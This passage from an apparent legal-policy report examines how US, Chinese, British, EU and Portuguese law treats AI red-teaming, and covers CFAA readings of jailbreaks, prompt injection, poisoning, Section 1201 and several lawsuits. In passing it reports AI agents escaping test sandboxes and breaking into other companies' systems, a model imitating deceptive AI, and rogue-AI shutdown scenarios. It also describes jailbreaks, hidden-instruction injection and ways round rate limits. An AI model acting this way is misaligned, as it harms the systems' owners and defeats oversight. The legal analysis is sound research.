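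Courts can limit some of what the government does. On August 27 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labeling it a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She suspended the ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Faegre Drinker. The case was about contracts rather than research, but it shows that a company can challenge a formal decision in court. An informal request to pause leaves much less for a judge to examine, and the company has to be willing to sue the agency that reviews its next model.

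### China's rules on reporting flaws

China already has a version of the first look that the NSA reportedly wants. Under rules that took effect on September 1, 2021, a company that makes network products must report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the state, but they limit what researchers may publish. Researchers generally may not:

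- publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the maker and reported to the authorities
- exaggerate the danger
- release tools made for exploiting the flaw
- give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the maker

Several of these rules would be normal in a Western company's disclosure policy. But ordinary coordinated disclosure lets the researcher publish eventually if the maker does nothing, and the Chinese rules set no such deadline. The Chinese state also learns about flaws before most makers can have repaired them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shares reports with bodies including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. American agencies also keep some of the flaws they find for their own use, but US law does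 not require every software company to report new ones to the government within two days.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging program that many servers use. The engineer reported it to the foundation that maintains the program, as most security researchers would have done. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government as well.

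The rules were written for software and hardware, and it is unclear whether they count a jailbreak as a flaw. Researchers at Chinese universities regularly publish jailbreak papers, so the rules have evidently not ended that work. The reported American proposal is much narrower, since it concerns cryptography. But Stamos complained in June that his government's behavior was closer to China's than to what he recognized as American, and a mandatory first look for an intelligence agency would be a stronger example of what he described.

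### Stopping an AI system in an emergency

Governments also have a reason to want more disruption research. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents hacked outside systems, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Faegre Drinker explains that the bill would require companies operating AI models to be able to shut them down, and to cut off accounts, users or patterns of activity that threaten a model's integrity. A company that used either power would have 15 days to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The bill was still a proposal in early September.

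A large AI model is hard to shut down because it runs as many copies in several data centers, and customers may have built it into a hospital's records or a bank's payments. An agent may also have started programs on other companies' computers that keep running after the model stops. To find out whether a kill switch works, researchers have to build a realistic copy of these systems, try to shut it down, and check what is still running. This is AI disruption research, and a company is poorly placed to be the only one doing it, for the same reasons it is poorly placed to be the only judge of its own safeguards. Without outside tests, the government would not learn whether the switch works until an emergency.

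The bill could even make such tests harder. On a plain reading, someone who probes a model for ways to make it stop is a threat to the model's integrity. A company facing fines of $2 million a day would be inclined to close that person's account before asking for an explanation. The reporting duty could also be too broad. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day, and if each ban required a report, the department would never find the few that mattered. Congress could solve both problems by exempting authorized tests and setting a threshold for reports.

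A switch also works only while the owner controls the system. It would not stop an open model that people run on their own machines, or one that had copied itself elsewhere. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government, examined how a government might respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered using nuclear explosions at high altitude to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized software to fight the AI or deprive it of computing power. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else and might still fail, and nobody has shown that the third would work. Governments therefore ought to welcome research into more precise ways to stop an AI system.

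None of this proves that the research should be public. The government could hire researchers, give them security clearances and have them work in secret, as it does with weapons. The NSA has the staff for it, and according to Defense One (2026), the agency was pushing in August to adopt AI faster. Secrecy is more attractive here than in most security research because the method has to keep working. An enemy who knew how to stop an American model could use the method against the hospitals and banks that depend on that model.

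AI models learn from published research, which is another reason for caution and one that cryptographers never had to consider. When Anthropic tested an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, the model sometimes behaved like a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. Willison, who quotes the company's report, adds that Anthropic began marking such transcripts so that developers could filter them out. A detailed public account of how to shut down a misbehaving model could likewise end up in the next model's training data and might make that model better at resisting shutdown, though nobody has shown that this would happen.

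These are good reasons for withholding the working details, but not for keeping the whole subject secret. Private companies run most of the systems that a government might have to stop, and their engineers can't fix a shutdown switch if they aren't cleared to know that it failed. The people who build a secret program also tend to be the ones who judge it. A workable compromise would let several independent teams test shutdown methods on isolated copies, without giving the owner a veto, and publish how often each method failed while keeping the steps confidential.

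The armed forces would be the hardest owners of AI systems to persuade to accept an off switch. They would have good reason to fear that an enemy might learn to use it, and would probably ask for an exemption for their own systems, which could be among the most important to be able to stop.

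## Does computer-misuse law already forbid the research?

An owner can report a researcher to the police, as FreeHour did in Malta, but prosecutors then need a law that the researcher has broken. In the United States this would usually be the CFAA, which Congress passed in 1984 and has expanded since. Researchers probably don't violate it by testing a model through their own accounts, but disrupting a service for its other users probably is a violation. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak is a crime, so lawyers reason from cases about police databases, scraped web pages and a dispute with a trade union.

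### Unauthorized access and intentional damage

Most charges against an AI researcher would rest on one of two provisions. The access provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. It applies to practically every computer on the internet. Someone who guesses a password, for example, has no authorization. Most research on hosted models runs through ordinary accounts, which give the researcher some authorization, so whether it violates this provision depends largely on what "exceed" means.

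The damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), makes it a crime to knowingly send a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Having an account is no defense. The Act defines damage broadly enough to include corrupting data or making a system harder to use. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, shows how broadly courts have applied this definition. One appeals court accepted that a union could damage a home builder's systems by sending so many calls and emails that the company struggled to use them. But courts generally don't count copying secrets as damage, because the data remain as complete and usable as before.

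Albert and colleagues explain that good faith doesn't defeat an access charge, because the charge requires only that the researcher meant to gain access. Good faith helps more against a charge of intentional damage, since a researcher who crashes a server by accident did not intend the damage. Two neighboring provisions cover reckless and accidental damage, but only by people who had no authorization to access the computer.

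Owners can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count toward that amount, and a large company's security team could spend that much in a day. But the Supreme Court has suggested that the losses must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files.

### Breaking the terms of service

Before 2021, a researcher's legal risk depended on which federal appeals court covered their state. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four appeals courts, covering states such as Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, that treated access for an improper purpose as exceeding authorization, which usually meant breaking a policy or the terms of service. Three others, covering states including New York and California, found a violation only if the person got past a technical barrier. As EFF complained, the broader reading let private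 companies make their own terms criminally enforceable.

The case closest to AI research is *Sandvig v. Barr*. A group of academics wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. They needed to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade, so they sued the government before starting and argued that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that their plan would not violate the CFAA and dismissed the case as moot. Because this was a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other courts.

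The Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion, which called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it, and the reason for entering doesn't matter. On this reading, the Florida officer who used Flock to look up his estranged wife's car probably did not violate the access provision, though other laws can still apply to him.

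The Court did not decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* adds that the opinion leaves unclear how a wrongdoer must get around the gate. An owner might therefore try rewording "do not jailbreak our model" as "you have no access to restricted outputs". No ruling excludes this, but I would be surprised if it worked, since the majority objected to making guilt depend on how an employer phrases a policy.

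Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA Exceeds Authorized Access Issue* (2021) predicted that the decision would affect disputes over scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and it soon did. LinkedIn had ordered the analytics company hiQ to stop copying public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 the appeals court for California and other western states held that hiQ probably did not need LinkedIn's authorization, because a page that anyone can open has no access restriction. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost on breach of contract, which is separate from hacking.

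When a model requires a login, its owner can revoke a user's access. In 2016 the same appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept entering Facebook users' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. So an account ban can have legal as well as practical consequences. If Larkfield's student opened a second account under another name after the company closed her first, she would run a much greater legal risk than she did with her original tests.

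### The main attacks before and after *Van Buren*

In 2020, while the Supreme Court was still considering the case, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined whether different attacks on a hosted model would violate the Act. They assumed the attacker was a paying customer under terms based on Google's.

| Attack | Access charge, narrow reading | Access charge, broad reading | Intentional damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
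| Altering an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Reconstructing private features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copying a model through its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Making a model do an unrelated job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before users download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
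| Exploiting bugs in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For five of the eight attacks, whether the researcher's access was illegal depended on which court heard the case. Copying a model might have been a crime in Boston but probably not in San Francisco. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt the narrow reading of the law, and it did. That resolved all five in the researcher's favor, unless a court later decides that contract terms can make access unauthorized.

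*Van Buren* also protects researchers from changes to terms of service since 2020. The terms in the study banned reverse engineering and scraping but did not mention tricking the model, so altering inputs was safe even on the broad reading. X's newer terms forbid jailbreaking. Under the old law in Texas, breaching such terms might have been enough for a prosecution.

The decision did not clarify what counts as damage. The "yes" for making a model do an unrelated job looks doubtful, because the example was an image classifier that researchers had made to count squares, and it could presumably still classify images for everyone else. In 2024 three of the same four authors suggested more cautiously that repurposing a model could count as damage if it also affected other users. The answer for poisoning is more convincing. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because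 it learned from its users, and some of them had taught it to make racist remarks. One user's prompts can't damage a chatbot in this way if it forgets each conversation.

### Whether a jailbreak is a break-in

The best-known argument that jailbreaks are already illegal comes from Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas. He uses "prompt injection" for any prompt that someone designs to defeat a model's restrictions, which includes jailbreaks. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues as follows:

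1. Under *Van Buren*, access is unauthorized if a technical gate closes off that part of the system.
2. A chatbot's content restrictions are code that separates permitted content from forbidden content.
3. Someone who defeats the restrictions with a prompt has therefore gone through a closed gate.
4. The model's answer is information obtained from a computer, even if the model composed it on the spot.
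5. Someone who designs a prompt for this purpose acts intentionally. A string of odd characters that nobody would type by accident helps to prove it.

Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to read or change restricted records. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty thinks the law should treat prompt injection the same way.

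Kilovaty acknowledges some difficulties. Kerr distinguishes real barriers from speed bumps, and nobody knows how good a filter must be to count as a barrier. Kilovaty suggests that the law may need to pay more attention to the user's state of mind and to what the model produced. *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), the law-review article that followed, proposes limiting prosecution to harmful and dangerous cases. That would protect people who trick a chatbot into writing something rude but harmless. It would give less protection to a researcher who asks a model for ransomware to see whether it will comply, because her output is as dangerous as a criminal's.

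Albert and colleagues partly agree with Kilovaty. They think one can reasonably argue that prompt injection violates the Act, even when a researcher does it in good faith, but that the Act could also be read more narrowly. Their analysis depends on whether the attacker types the prompt directly or plants it where someone else's AI will read it, and on whether the prompt only extracts information or also harms the system.

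Suppose a customer types a prompt that makes a model reveal confidential training data. The customer was allowed to use the text box, so the access charge depends on whether the model or its hidden instructions are a separate "area" of the system. *Van Buren* supports two readings. One passage describes entering a forbidden area, and a customer who only types in the usual box has not entered a new area. Albert and colleagues compare this customer to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Another passage describes obtaining information located in an off-limits area, which might not require entering it, so the leak itself could be enough to support the charge.

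If the customer's prompt harms the system, the damage provision matters more. Taking the service down for other users, even briefly, would count as damage, and corrupting other people's answers probably would too. But prosecutors might struggle to prove that the prompt caused a lasting change, since models can develop unexpected behavior without anyone causing it.

Planted prompts are harder to prosecute. If someone hides instructions in an email and the recipient's AI assistant follows them, the recipient is arguably the one who unwittingly accesses the system. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap, because the attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their access. This is a drawback of the narrow reading, since an email that makes an assistant leak its user's messages does far more harm than most jailbreaks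 yet may be harder to punish under the access provision.

Courts sometimes have rules other than hacking law for such cases. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a man who represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit and filed motions containing white text on a white background. The text told any AI reviewing the motions to agree with him. The judge, who was reading on paper, noticed the odd white space. In August 2026 he sanctioned the man under court rules that require good faith in filings. The decision appears to be the first of its kind in the United States.

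*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) rejects Kilovaty's conclusion more firmly. It argues that a jailbreaker only asks a question that the model will answer against its developer's wishes, and does not spoof a password or bypass a code restriction in the usual sense. It is hard to call this hacking. The same is true of removing the safeguards from an open model, since the developer has already given the user the whole model.

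This is the most persuasive view of ordinary jailbreaks. A content filter limits what people may do with a model, so it is more like the rule that Van Buren broke than like a gate that keeps people out. Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that language models process the operator's instructions and outside text as a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them, so it is hard to identify any gate that a prompt gets past. The comparison to SQL attacks also fails for jailbreaks, because an SQL attack exposes existing records that often belong to other people, whereas the ransomware that a model writes on request did not exist before. But the comparison works well if a prompt extracts another customer's messages, and fairly well if it extracts confidential training data. Researchers who study extraction therefore have more reason to worry than those who study jailbreaks.

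Owners sometimes use the word "hacking" more loosely. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was not accusing the Times of a crime, but Albert and colleagues reasonably see the remark as a warning of how an owner might describe a researcher.

Publishing an attack is different from carrying it out. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to stop three MIT students from giving a conference talk about flaws in its fare cards, arguing that the talk itself would transmit information that could damage a computer. At a hearing, the judge said that the law's damage provision probably did not cover speaking to an audience, but the case settled before he explained his reasoning in an opinion.

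### Five studies under the Act

The five studies below are invented. In each, the researcher has no special permission from the company, and the table considers only the CFAA.

| Study | Access charge | Damage charge | What would add to the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying adversarial prompts on one's own chatbot account | Probably fails | Fails if other users are unaffected | Continuing under a new name after a ban |
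| Posting a poisoned file on one's own website for AI crawlers to find | Probably fails | Possible, but untested | Announcing a plan to make a working model worse |
| Extracting training data through a paid interface | Uncertain | Probably fails | Getting into another customer's data |
| Testing the driving software in one's own car | Probably fails | Probably fails | Reaching the manufacturer's servers |
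| Overloading a live service | Probably fails if the service is public | Likely to succeed | Causing a long outage or hitting an essential service |

The website study is legally the strangest because the researcher never directly accesses the company's computers. The company's crawler fetches the file, and the company chooses to train on it. Albert and colleagues consider the argument that the crawler is only a conduit for an attacker who knows what will happen, but they call it novel and say a court might not accept it. A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by training her own small model on the file.

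Poison Fountain's supporters are in a weaker position than that researcher. The campaign openly aims to make AI companies' models worse, so prosecutors could easily show intent. They would still have to prove that a particular person's links damaged a particular model, and that a website owner "transmits" a file when a crawler downloads it. Artists who post pictures treated with Nightshade could make the same points in their defense and add that they were trying to deter unlicensed copying.

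Overloading a service is the only one of the five studies that a lawyer should simply tell the researcher not to do. The same test on a private copy would be lawful and probably produce better data. The car owner can authorize tests on the car's computers, but copyright law may still restrict breaking the software's locks. A test on a public road could also violate laws unrelated to computers.

The Act also applies poorly to patterned license plates. A plate that confuses a camera doesn't give anyone access to a restricted system, and the camera still works normally for the next car. Florida's ban on devices that obscure plates is a greater legal risk for Benn Jordan.

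Larkfield's student would probably be safe under the CFAA as long as she used the public demonstration site. If she tested on the housing office's live queue and pushed real families down the list, prosecutors could argue that she had impaired the integrity of its data. Inventing applicants could also expose her to other charges. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers often need to impersonate someone, and that federal wire fraud and identity theft laws could apply to them. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the student wants neither, so she should have a good defense. Her defense would be stronger if she did not use a real person's name.

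### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used the CFAA against people who bypassed an AI system's safeguards, but those people had also broken into the service. In July 2024 the company discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys, the codes that software uses to log in to a service, to generate forbidden images through its Azure OpenAI Service. It sued in a federal court in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) later named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as central figures in a network the company calls Storm-2139.

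According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group stole the keys, wrote software that let less skilled people use them, and routed the traffic through its own server. Its customers generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft sued under the CFAA, Section 1201, trademark law and racketeering law, and added state-law claims for trespass and interference with its contracts.

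The CFAA claim depends on the stolen keys. Microsoft alleges that only authenticated customers may enter the computers behind the service, and that the defendants had no right to enter them at all. Almost any lawyer would call that a closed gate. Microsoft sued three of the defendants for getting in even though they do not appear to have generated any forbidden content. A researcher who jailbreaks a model on her own account has not done what this claim describes, but one who tries a key that a customer left exposed online, to see whether it works, has come much closer.

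The Section 1201 claim could reach further. It is also mainly about the keys, but Microsoft alleges in it that the defendants circumvented the content filters and so gained access to parts of its software. Jailbreak researchers routinely try to get around content filters. Microsoft asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total, and an automated jailbreak study can easily send 2,500 prompts. Microsoft also objects in the complaint that the defendants' software recorded when the filter rejected a prompt, which any competent study of a filter would do.

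No court seems to have tested this theory. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) notes that by January 2025 a judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the seizure of the group's domains as the result of the case and mentions no final judgment. Defendants in Iran and Vietnam have little reason to contest claims about content filters in a Virginia court, so the case may never produce a useful precedent. Microsoft was targeting a criminal business, and nothing suggests that it wanted to frighten researchers, but another owner could copy the wording.

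AI companies may soon want a narrow reading of the Act for themselves. Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had compromised three companies' systems after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet during testing. Ballard Spahr suggests that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it deliberately switched off a model's safeguards and left the model online. A prosecutor would first have to show intentional access without authorization, which is difficult if nobody at the company intended the model to escape. A university lab that tests agents carelessly would face the same risk and have less money to defend itself.

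### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

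The department also said that certain breaches of terms of service do not justify federal charges on their own. Its examples included creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is very close to what Larkfield's student did.

The policy apparently remained in place in 2026, but it protects researchers only from federal prosecutors. Owners can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state laws, some of which, like California's, closely resemble the CFAA. As Albert and colleagues stress, the department can also change the policy at any time, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. After the Fable 5 episode, researchers might reasonably hesitate to rely on the administration's goodwill.

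The definition also fits AI research imperfectly. Extracting private data from a model is clearly investigating a security flaw, but showing that a model gives worse medical advice to women may not be, although that finding could matter more. Like most protection for good-faith research, the policy does not cover Jordan or the makers of Nightshade.

### Britain, the European Union and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. A separate offense covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they will. The Act has traditionally offered no defense for research in the public interest, so British researchers depend heavily on the owner's consent. Eurostar's published disclosure policy was therefore legally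 valuable to Pen Test Partners.

In 1997 a British court held that two police officers who obtained vehicle details from the police computer for private reasons had not committed the access offense. Two years later the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, criticized part of the reasoning. So British law has no test as clear as the gates test in *Van Buren*, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat a jailbreak.

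The security industry has campaigned for years for a statutory defense, which would let researchers justify their work in court. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at changing the Act to protect researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. His speech marked a change of attitude, but it doesn't give researchers a legal defense.

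The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize illegal access, at least where someone gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, and encourages governments to create legal ways to find and report security flaws. But the preamble does not create a defense, and member states may pass stricter laws. The directive had been in force for years when Maltese police searched the students' homes.

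Portugal has gone further. In December 2025 it added an article to its cybercrime law that exempts some security research from punishment, without requiring the owner's consent. Researchers must:

- aim only to find flaws that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them
- seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay
- promptly report the flaw to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority
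- do no more than is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services or changing data
- avoid certain methods altogether, including overload attacks, phishing and password theft

Defendants can rely on Portugal's law in court, unlike the American policy. Belgium has had a similar protection since 2023, but researchers there need the national cybersecurity center's consent before they publish. Portugal's law would probably cover a researcher who found that a chatbot leaked its customers' messages. It is less clear that a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability, and the law's condition about money could cause trouble for an independent researcher whose income comes from bounties.

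Portuguese researchers must also keep the data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. This makes sense for ordinary software, but if a company can't repair its model, the ten-day period never begins.

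## Do contracts and copyright law forbid it?

Testing an AI system through an ordinary account is rarely a crime, but it often breaks a contract. Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safety measures or sending more than a set number of requests, and a researcher who wants to know how a model fails may need to do both. An owner who sues for breach of contract usually can't win much. The owner could win far more if a jailbreak also violated Section 1201 of US copyright law, but the US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that it probably does not.

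### What an owner can win in court

Some companies ban a technique, as X did with jailbreaking, while others ban particular results. xAI's rules, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons". Midjourney's terms told users not to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". Because of the word "try", a test could break the rule even if the model refused to copy anything.

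A term that forbids publishing test results, like Larkfield's, may not be enforceable. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many standard terms that stop customers from publishing reviews and assessments. Madelyne Xiao, Andrew Sellars and Sarah Scheffler mention in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the Federal Trade Commission has used the Act against companies that tried to suppress reviews with such terms. But the Act would not require Larkfield to reopen the student's account.

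For other breaches, a court normally tries to put the owner where it would have been if the user had kept the promise. A researcher who has paid for her queries and broken nothing has cost the owner very little, so Xiao and colleagues put the usual damages "at or near zero". Bad publicity may cost the owner far more, but courts are reluctant to award damages for that in contract cases. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped X for critical research. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024, partly under a state law against lawsuits that punish public advocacy, and would not let X recover for harm to its reputation. X appealed.

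A lawyer may therefore advise a researcher to break the terms. Professional rules forbid lawyers from advising a client to commit a crime or fraud, but allow them to recommend breaching a contract when the benefit outweighs the likely drawbacks. Universities can be more nervous than the researcher's own lawyer because they do not want to be the test case.

An account ban usually harms a researcher more than damages would, and the system's owner can impose one without going to court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a team that left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main jailbreak experiment because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The artist who tested Midjourney had to open two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too without refunding the subscriptions. A ban can also stop unrelated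 work that depends on the same account. Banned researchers have few arguments for getting back in, since nobody has much of a legal right to be on a company's platform.

### xAI's suit against a Grok user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company accuses him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web, xAI is seeking unspecified damages and a permanent court order against him.

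xAI relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's costs if other people sue it over what the user did. Several people are already suing xAI over sexual images of them that Grok created, and Techdirt reports that the company wants Harwood to pay for his victims' lawsuits. A breach of contract could become very expensive this way. xAI's own loss from a few prompts may be close to zero, but a jury could award the victims a great deal.

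Techdirt objects that xAI is suing a user for something its tool allowed, after Elon Musk had promoted Grok images that put people in bikinis. That may be a good reason to hold xAI responsible too, but it is a poor defense for someone accused of making abuse images.

The case has little in common with research apart from the prompts that Harwood allegedly used to defeat Grok's safeguards. xAI describes real victims, and nothing suggests that he was testing the model or meant to report a flaw. A researcher who uses invented people and keeps the outputs private gives nobody else a reason to sue the company, so the indemnity clause has nothing to cover. She would run a greater risk if she published a fake sexual image of a real celebrity to prove that the model would make one. OpenAI's business terms contain a similar indemnity clause.

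The outcome might still hurt researchers. Few people will want to defend Harwood, so a judge could accept xAI's reading of its terms after hearing little argument against it. The ruling would not bind other courts, but other owners could quote it in their letters to researchers. xAI enforces its rules far more often by suspending accounts than by suing. By its own count, it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 by the time it sued Harwood.

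### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, when it feared that people would use the internet to spread perfect copies of films, music and software. The section bans bypassing a lock only if the lock "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and the copyright owner has not authorized the bypass.

Under the statute, a lock is a measure that normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. A password is the standard example. Circumventing the lock means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it.

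Microsoft sought damages of $200 to $2,500 per act from Storm-2139 under Section 1201. An owner can win these damages without proving any loss, so a Section 1201 claim could be worth far more than one for breach of contract.

The statute permanently exempts some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. People who want an exemption have to show that the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses, or probably will within three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

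The most useful exemption for AI researchers covers good-faith security research. It applies to devices that the researcher lawfully acquired, and to systems whose owner or operator has authorized the test. A researcher can break the locks on the driving software in her own car to look for security flaws. She could do the same with a used Flock camera if she had bought it lawfully. Flock has claimed that one of its critics obtained a device illegally, and whether that was true would matter in court. The exemption covers only breaking the lock. Distributing a tool for doing so can still be illegal, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

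### The 2024 request to exempt AI research

Showing that a model is biased may not count as security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let people bypass the access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Klyman and other academics supported them. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office stressing the value of such research.

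The opponents were ACT (a trade group for app developers), two bodies concerned with the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. No AI developer objected under its own name. The disc bodies were worried because manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions. At the hearing, the coalition's representative complained that the exemption would cover "any computer under the sun". The complaint was fair, because the supporters' proposed wording covered programs on any device on which an AI system operates. The opponents also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that contracts were the real obstacle.

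The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with those last two arguments. She considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law but recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. An exemption would only lift the ban on breaking digital locks, and a company could still close the account of anyone who relied on it. Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were breaking locks at all.

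| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | Why Perlmutter did not think Section 1201 applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account ban | Opening a new account | A valid login does not bypass the login system |
| Limit on the number of requests | Waiting between requests | This complies with the limit |
| Limit on the number of requests | Changing internet address | The limit does not appear to control access to a work |
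| Filters, hidden instructions and safety training | Jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like other prompts, and countless ordinary prompts get through anyway |
| Safety training | Training the model further on new data | Harmless training can weaken the safeguards by accident |

Perlmutter also wanted evidence that Section 1201 had deterred somebody. The supporters described a general fear of lawsuits but named no study abandoned because of this law. The team that gave up on Ernie had blamed account suspensions and request limits, and it had tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Her standard is hard to meet, because abandoned studies are seldom published. But several supporters did this kind of research themselves and could have described a project of their own.

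### Why some supporters were pleased

After the decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that AI red teamers had "cause to celebrate". Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's analysis, had argued for the exemption at the hearing on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council. The council had also asked the Office to confirm that common research techniques do not violate Section 1201, and the Office mostly did. A researcher whom a company threatens under Section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt can now quote the Office's reasoning in reply.

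If Section 1201 does not apply to jailbreak prompts, that is in one way better than an exemption, which lasts three years and protects only people who meet its conditions. Anyone could then write such prompts without violating the section, including an artist without a university's backing. Perlmutter warned that an exemption could imply that everyone it did not cover was breaking the law.

The Office's opinion does not bind courts, though, and it rests on what Perlmutter called a thin record. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA supported the exemption but disagreed with Perlmutter about jailbreaks used to read the system prompt, which it argued do circumvent a lock. This is more plausible than the same claim about ordinary jailbreaks, because the system prompt is an existing text that somebody wrote and tried to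 hide. Perlmutter's answer was that a jailbreak prompt does not disable the safeguards as a technical measure. That still seems right, but a court could reasonably side with NTIA.

Encryption is a clearer problem. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted face recognition model. A researcher who lawfully owns the phone can probably decrypt the model to look for security flaws. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis suggests that decrypting it to test whether it works worse on dark skin is probably still illegal.

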